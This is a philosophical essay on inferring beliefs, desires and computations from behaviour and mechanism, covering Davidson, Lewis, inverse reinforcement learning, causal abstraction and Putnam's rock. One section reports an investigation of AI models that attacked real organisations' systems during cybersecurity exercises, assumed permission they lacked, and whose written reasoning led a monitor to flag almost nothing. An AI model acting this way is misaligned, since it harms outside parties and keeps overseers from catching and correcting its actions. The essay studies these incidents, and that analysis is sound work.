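Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. He assumed the interpreter already knew which sentences the speaker holds true. Suppose she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. This depends both on what the sentence means and on what she believes about the weather. The interpreter could infer either one from the other, but at first knows neither.

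Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter makes the speaker as intelligible as possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, the assumption that the speaker is largely rational, and correspondence, the assumption that her beliefs are largely true. If she says "Es regnet" when it is raining, we can therefore suppose that she believes it is raining, and infer that this is what the sentence means. We then check this against her use of "regnet" in other sentences. We can still attribute false beliefs to her when they make more sense of what she does.

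Davidson accepted that the principle of charity leaves some choices of interpretation open. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does not rule out reinterpretations like Putnam's exchange of cats and dogs, but Davidson thought such choices were harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Another kind of choice affects which of a speaker's sentences are true. If someone calls emeralds "blue", we can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson held that no fact decides between these interpretations. That may be too pessimistic, since we could ask her about other things. If she also calls grass and limes "blue", it is simpler to say that she means green, but if emeralds are the only green things she calls "blue", it is simpler to say that she is wrong about emeralds. This helps only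 if we prefer simpler interpretations, which is a further assumption.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more evidence. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of each particle in his body, his whole history and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis asked how far these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means.

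He proposed six principles, two of which deal directly with beliefs and desires:

- **Charity:** Karl believes roughly what we would have believed with his evidence and training, including any errors we would have made. His desires should likewise come from basic values something like ours.
- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of the things he could have done, the one he did should have the highest expected utility, which means the highest average value when he weights each outcome by how likely he thinks it is.

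The other four principles mainly concern language. Lewis criticised Davidson's method for relying too much on speech and too little on other behaviour. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one kind of behaviour among others, and then to assign meanings to his words. McCarthy set similar conditions on ascribing beliefs to machines.

The principle of charity helps the interpreter choose between interpretations of the employee's behaviour. If she knows that her company has just announced record profits, the hopeful interpretation fits her evidence better. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that what she should conclude from the announcement depends on her earlier beliefs, which the interpreter doesn't yet know.

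Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* argues that critics often misunderstand Lewis. On Elliott's reading, Lewis thought that people are rational enough for ordinary explanations of their behaviour to work, not that they maximise expected utility exactly. Lewis also had principles of fit, which link mental states to their usual causes and effects. For example, if round things in front of Karl's eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. These principles give the interpreter evidence about beliefs from sources other than choices. They should rule out an interpretation on which an employee expects a pay rise against all her evidence, though probably not one on which she is slightly too hopeful.

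Lewis accepted the indeterminacy between rabbits and stages of their lives. He also granted that his constraints might conflict, as they could for a compulsive thief with confused desires, and that different compromises would then give different interpretations. But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, desires or means by whole sentences. If someone proved otherwise, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this his "credo", and it is hard to see what could count against it.

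Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that any behaviour would trivially confirm Charity and Rationalization. This is less true of Charity when it takes the agent's evidence into account. But if the only requirement is that the agent's actions make sense given some set of beliefs and desires, some set will always work.

### Two boxes, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a precise version of this point. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which means using a machine to infer what people want from what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes, so the machine must also infer how rational they are.

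They represent what a person wants as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

π = p(R)

The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including biases and errors. The machine can observe the policy, but not the planner or the reward.

Suppose that a man always takes the left of two boxes. Here are three explanations:

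| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational and wants the left box | 1 | 0 | Takes the box with the higher reward |
| He is anti-rational and wants the right box | −1 | 0 | Takes the box with the lower reward |
| He wants nothing and has a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the left box whatever the rewards |

How a robot should help him depends on which explanation is correct. It should hand him the left box if he is rational and the right box if he is anti-rational. If he wants nothing, the choice of box makes no difference.

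A one-line proof shows that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner: a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is compatible with every reward function. A robot that tries to infer the reward function from behaviour could therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

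Watching the man in more situations does not solve the problem. Suppose we move the chocolate from the left box to the right one, and he takes the right one. This rules out a habit of always taking the left box, but he could still have a habit of taking the box with chocolate in it, or be anti-rational and want to avoid chocolate. The problem remains even if the observer knows what the man would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

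In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh described two milder problems. First, adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change which behaviour is best. This is harmless because the agent's preferences stay the same. Second, one environment may not reveal enough about the reward, but an observer can solve this by watching a perfectly rational agent in many environments. An observer can therefore identify much of the reward if the agent is known to be rational, but none of it if nothing is known about the planner.

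### Why simplicity does not help

One could reject anti-rationality and fixed habits as needlessly strange and choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity K of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Applying a planner to a reward to get the policy takes very little extra code, so no planner and reward that produce the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can also turn the policy into each of the three explanations in the table. For the first, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and adds an instruction to take the action with the highest reward. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be.

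The first explanation is also the sensible one in the two-box example, but applying the same method to a human life leads to the absurd conclusion that the person was perfectly rational and wanted to do everything they did, including every slip of the tongue.

Second, we can reverse any sensible explanation. Let −R be the reward function with every sign changed, and let −p be a planner that changes the signs of a reward function and then does what p would do. The two changes cancel:

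−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Describing the reversed pair takes only a few more symbols, so

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. An account of someone as a fairly rational person who wants to be healthy is thus about as simple as an account of the same person as perversely irrational and wanting to be ill.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to describe people's actual biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a sensible account contains judgements that do not follow from the policy alone.

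The results depend on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the sensible account and every other account is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as changing a sign are short, as they are in any ordinary one. The reversal argument needs little more than this assumption, and that argument alone shows that we cannot use simplicity to determine what a person wants.

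### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that no amount of observation can supply. A common one is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. For the two boxes it gives

P(left) / P(right) = exp(β(R(left) − R(right)))

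where β measures how reliably the man chooses what he wants. If he takes the left box 88% of the time, then β multiplied by the difference in reward is about 2. He might be reliable and have a slight preference, with β = 2 and a difference of 1, or be less reliable and have a stronger preference, with β = 1 and a difference of 2. If β could be negative, he might even prefer the right box. Assuming that β is positive is enough to show which box he wants, but we would need to know its value to say how much he wants it.

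The assumption that people are noisily rational fails when they make the same mistake repeatedly, because the observer will conclude that they wanted the result. Owain Evans and colleagues instead assumed that people may have particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the biases and preferences together. A later approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's behaviour. Both can recover more of what people want than assuming noisy rationality alone, provided that their assumptions about the planner are roughly right. If those assumptions are wrong, the machine may assign high confidence to badly mistaken conclusions.

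People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

### Did the models believe that it was real?

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to choose between explaining its models' behaviour by their beliefs or by their desires. Several of the models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation.

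In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. A model that thought the systems were unreal might have stopped if it had known they were real, while a model that did not care whether they were real would have gone ahead anyway. Both would have done the same thing in the exercise, so Anthropic looked for other evidence.

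Anthropic began with the models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, described the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72% of the time and clearly identified them as real in only three cases. Anthropic then showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

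Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to its plan, but the figure later fell almost to zero. When Anthropic described the question as a private note, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%. These answers are hard to treat as simple reports of a belief, since the model had the same evidence whoever would read them.

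The most informative tests were replays, in which Anthropic edited part of the transcript and let the model continue. At one point, adding evidence that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said they were real from about 11% to 88%. It still took the harmful course about 45% of the time, as often as before. This counts against the idea that it acted only because it believed the systems were unreal. But when Anthropic stated explicitly in the transcript that the target was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. So it was not completely indifferent to whether the systems were real.

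These results fit more than one combination of belief and desire. Perhaps Mythos 5 came to think that the systems were probably real but gave so little weight to harming them that it would stop only if it were certain. Or perhaps it gave harm more weight, and what it wrote about the evidence did not reflect how likely it thought harm was. Some evidence also supports an explanation like the fixed habit. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue a course of action because it had already begun it.

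The replays gave different results for two other models. An internal research model stopped its attack in only 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally recognised a real company. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the statement said that the situation was simulated. Whether this model took the situation to be real clearly affected what it did, but it had not weighed the evidence fairly. While trying to decide whether the internet was real, the model interpreted 31% of its observations as signs that it was, whereas a separate copy interpreted 66% of the same observations that way.

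Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, so a belief that the target was unreal cannot explain what it did. The model acted against the target in 69% of replays, and in 67% when given more evidence that the target was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, with the remaining actions mostly limited to reading information, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model seems to have assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, and whether this covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

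Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, one tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can contain made-up content. Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved both biased reasoning and recklessness, though its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

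Inferring what a model cares about from the replays also requires the normative assumption that a model which cared about harm would act differently when it had better evidence of harm. This assumption is reasonable, but a sufficiently perverse planner would violate it.

A monitor that accepts a model's own account of its beliefs can miss actions it would otherwise flag. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

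## How an interpretation extends to lower levels

If Claude Mythos 5 did believe that its target was simulated, some pattern in its activations presumably realised that belief. To say which pattern, we need an abstraction map from activations to beliefs. Such maps are easy to write down, but most are useless, and a useful one has to fit how both the activations and the beliefs change.

### Fourteen maps, two survivors

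The box with the lamp is a small example. Each press of "step" moves its counter from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, while the two-state machine with the same behaviour alternates between Even and Odd. If we set aside the lamp and the "wait" button for now, an abstraction map τ labels each of the counter's four states Even or Odd. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to do this, and two give every state the same label, which leaves 14.

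Most of the 14 fail at once. Suppose τ labels 0 and 1 Even, and 2 and 3 Odd. A press takes the counter from 0 to 1, which τ translates as Even. If we translate first, 0 becomes Even, and a press takes the two-state machine from Even to Odd. A correct map gives the same result in either order:

τ(next(s)) = toggle(τ(s))

On the left, we run the counter and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the starting state and then run the two-state machine. Mathematicians draw this as a square and say the diagram commutes when both routes from one corner to the opposite corner give the same result.

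The condition forces neighbouring states to have different labels, so the label of 0 determines the other three. Only two maps satisfy it. One labels 0 and 2 Even, and the other labels them Odd. The lamp lights on a step from 0 or 2 in the first machine and on a step from Even in the second. This excludes the map that labels 0 and 2 Odd only if a lit lamp at one level has to count as a lit lamp at the other. If the map can also exchange "on" and "off", it is allowed again.

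Software engineers use maps of this sort to check programs. One example is the rule that two odd numbers have an even sum, which lets them predict whether any such sum is odd or even without doing the addition. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the standard 1977 framework for these checks is a special case of a general theory of how causal models at different levels are related.

### Theories that hold within limits

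McCarthy had a looser relation in mind when he wrote about machine beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he imagined a detailed theory T, which describes the world by a state *s*, and an approximate theory T′, which describes it by a state *s*′. The predicate atp(*s*, T′) is true when the approximate theory applies to the world in state *s*, and corr(*s*, *s*′) is true when the two states correspond. He required that

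if atp(s, T′), then corr(s, s′) for some s′

Certain quantities in the two theories must also agree, so that f(*s*) = f′(*s*′) whenever the states correspond. The first condition allows the approximate theory to fail in some cases. For example, a description of a computer in ones and zeros stops applying if the chip overheats and its voltages drift into the gap between the ranges for zero and one.

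McCarthy also allowed the approximate theory to contain functions that correspond to nothing in the detailed one. Someone might be able to define such a function in the detailed theory, but he thought the definition would often seem arbitrary, because people had only ever used the concept inside the approximate theory.

His main examples are concepts that depend on what would have happened under different conditions. He wanted to call a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To judge this, we have to change only the intentions, which is easy in a theory with separate variables. For example, if u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, then when all three variables are 1, we can say that u would have been 5 if x had been 2. In the world, there may be no definite state that differs only in x, and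 someone could object that if x had been 2, y would have been 3.

McCarthy gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about why a student fell. One says the student would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he placed his weight. After watching a film, they agree that the first was right. Neither has worked out an alternative world in detail, but they share a theory of skiing, and the answer may be quite rigorous within that theory.

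So a description in terms of beliefs and intentions can be correct even if some of its terms have no natural definition at lower levels. This matters when asking whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that its target was real. To answer from the activations, someone has to decide which change to the activations would alter only the model's belief about whether the target was real.

### Matching interventions

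Causal abstraction makes this decision explicit. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the system and the computation as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that sets its value, usually from the values of others. A hard intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds it at a fixed value. Two maps then connect the models: τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. The higher-level model H is an exact transformation of the lower-level model L if

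τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every lower-level intervention *i* that ω covers. If we intervene on the system, run it and translate the result, we get what the higher-level model gives when we make the matching intervention there. The two models therefore agree about what happens and about what would happen if someone interfered.

To define the maps in a constructive abstraction, we sort the lower-level variables into separate groups, one for each higher-level variable, and may leave some out. A rule for each group then gives the higher-level value that each state of the group realises.

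Sometimes the groups only become visible after a translation, a reversible recoding of the lower-level variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system under some permitted translation. The restriction to permitted translations matters because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps fit any algorithm to any network.

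### Same or different

Their worked example comes from a test that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces should get a "yes", as should a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons have not succeeded.

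A circuit of three XNOR gates solves the problem. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. Gate B₁ compares the first two objects, B₂ compares the other two, and C compares the outputs of B₁ and B₂.

The lower-level system is a small neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each and one output. The first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

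h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first two inputs are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise, one of h₁ and h₂ is positive. Their sum, d₁, is therefore the size of the difference between the first two inputs, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference between the inputs in the second pair.

The units in the second hidden layer compute ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

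y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Match | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Differ | Match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

Without the minus sign, the weights would be +0.99, the last row would come to 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "no" to two unmatched pairs.

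The abstraction map sends each input to itself. It maps h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 when they are equal, and maps h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. C is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* shows that every map of this form combines three operations. This map uses all three by dropping the second hidden layer, merging units into pairs, and merging all the unequal states of a pair into a single value.

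For the intervention test, both models receive the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so both answer "no". In the circuit, holding B₁ at 1 changes the answer to "yes". The matching change in the network is to set h₁ and h₂ to 0, the value both have when the first pair matches. Then d₁ and y are both 0, so the network also answers "yes".

Researchers call this an interchange intervention because it gives part of the system the state it would have had on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that change the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. In this example, it is 100% with inputs of 0 and 1.

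As McCarthy's account would lead us to expect, the match holds only if the map leaves out states that the network never reaches by itself. At least one of h₁ and h₂ is 0 on every input, so the two are equal only when both are 0. Suppose we force both to 1 while the second pair matches. If the map covered this state, it would translate it as "the first pair matches", and the circuit would answer "yes". But d₁ is now 2 and y is 0.02, so the network answers "no".

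Training rarely produces anything so tidy. When Atticus Geiger and colleagues looked for the same circuit in a network trained on the task, they could not find it by grouping neurons. They found it after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. *Causal Abstraction* has a simple example of what a rotation can reveal. Two units store two binary inputs, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees:

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit |
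|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

Neither unit stores just one input. To change the second input from 1 to 0 while the first stays at 1, we have to change both units at once, from their values in the third row to those in the first. Rotating the axes back gives one variable for each input, which makes it simple to intervene on either.

### What a group of neurons inherits

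A successful map offers one way to assign content to neurons. Suppose we know that the last two inputs represent facial expressions and the output represents an answer. Then B₂ in the circuit represents whether the two expressions are the same. On the inheritance proposal, h₃ and h₄ together represent this too, because they have B₂'s role in the network. Neither represents it alone, since h₃ is also 0 for some pairs of different expressions.

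Geiger, Harding and Icard check the proposal against three conditions: the vehicle carries information about the thing it represents, the system uses that information in its task, and the vehicle can be wrong. The swap shows that the network uses the state of the pair, but it is harder to show that the vehicle can be wrong.

Imagine a network that works like this one, except that a smile and a smirk put h₃ and h₄ into the state that normally means a match. The network then gives wrong answers, and it is natural to say that it misrepresents the two faces as the same. But the XNOR circuit no longer fits the network perfectly, while a different circuit does. The second gate of that circuit outputs 1 for two equal expressions or for a smile with a smirk. If the neurons inherit their content from this more accurate abstraction, they have not misrepresented the faces. Fodor's "dog or badly lit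 horse" example raises the same problem.

To keep counting the wrong answers as errors, we have to prefer the circuit that fits the behaviour less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this circuit may explain more because it is simpler, or because a larger system treats the wrong answers as mistakes and tends to correct them. Simplicity did not help us infer what people want, because the absurd explanations were just as simple. It should help more here, because an exception for smirks makes a circuit longer.

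Preferring an imperfect fit also means giving up a strict definition, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an all-or-nothing relation makes it difficult to reason about partial explanations. *Causal Abstraction* gives a graded version that averages the mismatch over a chosen range of interventions. For example, a model might round two whole numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 17 and 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, whereas adding first and rounding afterwards gives 40. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average mismatch is 4.5. Whether that is close enough depends on the model's purpose, and a different range of numbers could change the average.

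Translations can also make the vehicle very abstract. After a rotation, it is something like a direction in activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a stranger case, a circuit in which one unit compares the first pair of inputs, a second unit computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. No unit compares the second pair, but the two units agree exactly when the second pair matches, so a translation can recover B₂ (whether the second pair matches) from them. To change B₁ (whether the first pair matches) without changing B₂, we have to fix the first unit's value and also give the second unit a new rule that ignores the first pair. The vehicle of "the first pair matches" is then closer to an operation that someone could perform on the circuit than to a state of the circuit.

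Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, but recognise that many people would deny that the circuit runs the XNOR algorithm. That objection is reasonable, because if a content belongs only to a way of rewiring the circuit, it's hard to see where in the circuit's activity a researcher could find it.

### One device, two gates

So far, we have known which computation to look for. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes a device for which this is in doubt. It has two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

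| | Second input low | Second input medium | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First input low** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **First input medium** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **First input high** | Medium | Medium | High |

To describe the device as a logic gate, we have to sort its three voltage ranges into ones and zeros. If low and medium count as 0 and high counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If low counts as 0 and medium and high count as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the device is an OR gate.

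There are 2³ − 2 = 6 maps that sort the three ranges into two values and use both. The two that put low and high together fail because the same input values would give different outputs, since two low inputs give a low output but a low and a high input give a medium one. The other four are the two groupings above and their mirror images, which exchange 0 and 1, as in the burglar alarm. So unlike the counter, which allowed one grouping with a choice of labels, this device allows two different groupings of the voltages.

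Neither grouping is contrived. Each puts neighbouring voltages together and correctly predicts what the device would do if someone changed an input. Shagrir claims only that engineers could build systems that allow two such groupings, not that every physical system does.

The ambiguity also grows as the circuit gets larger. A second device outputs high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Under the first grouping, it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, so together the two devices add two binary digits. Under the second grouping, both devices are OR gates, which together cannot add binary digits.

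A third device gives a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if either is low, and a medium output otherwise. It is an AND gate under both groupings. But when both inputs are medium, the event is 0 and 0 giving 0 under one grouping, and 1 and 1 giving 1 under the other. If 1 means "true", we would know that the device computes "and" but not whether it had just received two truths or two falsehoods.

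### Why consistency settles so little

Maps that commute can be chained. If one map correctly takes voltages to gates, and another takes gates to program variables, applying one after the other correctly takes voltages to program variables. Call the combined map τ, and let I be an interpretation of the program. Each voltage state *s* that τ covers then has an inherited content:

content(s) = I(τ(s))

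The resulting interpretation is consistent at every level, because each voltage state means whatever the program state it realises means. But the formula works for any interpretation I. If Putnam's exchange of cats and dogs gives a rival interpretation of the program, that interpretation extends to the voltage states through the same abstraction map and is just as consistent there. Agreement between levels is therefore no evidence that the original interpretation was right.

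Going down a level also adds choices. We may have to choose a grouping, as with Shagrir's device, and the lower level usually has distinctions that the higher one lacks. The counter's states 0 and 2 both inherit the meaning "an even number of steps", but this doesn't determine whether the difference between them means anything more, such as whether the number of steps is divisible by four.

Shagrir draws a stronger conclusion, which he first argued for in *Content, computation and externalism*. A device may implement several logical structures at once, but when we explain how it performs a task we usually cite only one. The device's voltages can't determine which one, because they support all of them. Shagrir thinks that content, or what the device's states represent, determines it. If low and medium outputs both stand for apples and high outputs stand for oranges, the device computes AND.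 If it were moved to a place where medium outputs also stand for oranges, it would compute OR, with no change inside.

If he is right, the inheritance proposal is partly backwards for such devices. It uses the map to find out what the voltages mean, but we would already need to know something about what they mean to choose the map.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Joe Dewhurst deny that we have to choose between AND and OR. On their view, the device's computational structure is the full three-valued table, and AND and OR are descriptions that people add for other purposes. Shagrir objects that this distinguishes computations too finely. Two sensors could do the same job by the same AND operation, but if one of them also distinguished an extra voltage range, they would be performing different computations. Coelho Mollo accepts this consequence, because a device with three stable values can do more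 than a device with two. Dewhurst concedes that his version might imply that no two physical systems ever compute the same thing, and calls this a serious issue.

Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the device selects the computation, but denies that it has to be content. He suggests looking at what the device does in the larger system. If its output drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, we should group medium with low, and the device is an AND gate. Shagrir replies that the arm may also have three responses, staying still for low, moving a little for medium and moving a lot for high. Then we have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving, which is the original problem applied to the arm.

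Others therefore look beyond the body to the environment. Suppose such a device controls an animal's leg, producing a twitch for medium and a hard kick for high. If the device evolved because hard kicks drive off predators, medium belongs with low. If it evolved because any movement dislodges biting flies, medium belongs with high. Defenders of this approach say that function isn't just content under another name, because a heart has the function of pumping blood but represents nothing. Shagrir doesn't rule out such an account, but he wants to see one that never has the same trouble with grouping. Evolution might have favoured the leg's response for both reasons. He adds that if function and content always selected the same structure, content might simply consist in function, and his view would survive.

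The philosopher Frances Egan rejects the demand. She holds that content is only a "gloss", a convenient way of describing a system whose workings we can explain without it. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, challenged her with a simpler gate that has two voltages and connects two pressure sensors to an arm. In one arrangement, high voltage signals pressure, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the other, low voltage signals pressure, and the arm moves only if both are pressed. We would explain the first arm's movement by OR and the second's by AND, although the gate is the same. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the arrangements differ in which voltages reach the gate. This is a causal fact, and she sees nothing left indeterminate once we have specified how the gate responds to each voltage.

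Egan is right that we can predict what both arms do without mentioning content. But the voltages alone don't explain why "or" is the right word for one arrangement and "and" for the other. Shagrir points out that if this choice isn't part of the theory, the logical function is a gloss too. That would be awkward for Egan, who holds that a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes. An engineer can repair the arm without settling this dispute, but finding out what the gate's voltages represent requires knowing what the sensors respond to, and no map between the gate's own levels contains that information.

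## Whether one system can be read as running many algorithms

Shagrir's device fits two logic gates because engineers can sort its voltages in two sensible ways. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that if we can sort physical states however we like, we can find any computation in almost any object, including a rock. We would then learn nothing about a neural network from being told that it runs a particular algorithm.

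### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through Putnam's construction for a machine with no inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. The machine should change state once a minute, going through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07.

Putnam assumed that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because the radiation and gravity that reach it from outside keep changing. We can therefore collect all the states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁, do the same for the second minute, and continue up to s₇. No physical state belongs to two collections. We then define two larger groups:

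a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA exactly on time. With a suitable grouping of its states, it would also go through the states of any other machine without inputs.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule the wall out. His deeper complaint was that physics contains no ones and zeros. An observer has to assign them, so in his view nobody could discover that a brain is a computer the way people discovered that the heart is a pump.

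Putnam granted that we cannot read just any rock as running a machine with inputs and outputs, because a rock gives the wrong outputs. But he claimed that a system runs every machine that would give the same outputs for the same inputs. If so, the two-state lamp machine is also the four-state counter, and an engineer who opened the box could not tell which of them was inside.

### Clocks, dials and recorders

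Some critics object that groups such as *a* are unnatural, as Lewis might have done. Chalmers doubted that anyone could objectively separate natural groups from unnatural ones. He objected instead that Putnam's map describes only what happened on one occasion. A system that implements the alternating machine must go from A to B whenever it is in a state labelled A, however it got there. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have been slightly cooler, and its state might have had no label. The map also leaves out rules the machine did not use that day. If the machine's table includes a rule that C leads to D, but the machine never reached C, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

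Chalmers then showed that adding a clock and a dial to the object answers both objections. The clock reliably goes through a long series of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. We label the clock's states A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and C, D and whatever follows D when it is at 2. Every rule in the table now holds, including the rules for states that never occur. Chalmers concluded that machines without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat itself.

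With a recorder, a system can also be read as running an algorithm that branches on its inputs. Suppose we attach a paper tape to the two-state lamp machine and print every button press on it. Each history of presses now leaves the whole system in a different state, so we can label each state with the number that the four-state counter would have reached. Under this labelling, the system follows all the counter's rules for every possible sequence of presses, and the lamp behaves correctly. By this standard the two-state machine with a tape is a four-state counter, although the tape has no effect on the lamp. In Chalmers's example, a device that always outputs zero would, with a recorder and a dial, implement a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

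In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop replied to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that any open system goes through the trace of a program's run over a limited time, which Chalmers had already granted. Such a trace is of little use to an interpreter, because the rock only supplies different states to label. To extend the labels past 12:07, we would have to work out what the machine does next and label the rock's states accordingly.

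### Parts that vary separately

Chalmers's solution was to describe a machine's state as a list of substates, each in its own physical region. He called such a machine a combinatorial state automaton. To implement one, a system must follow the rules for every combination of substates, including combinations that arise only if someone sets one part by hand.

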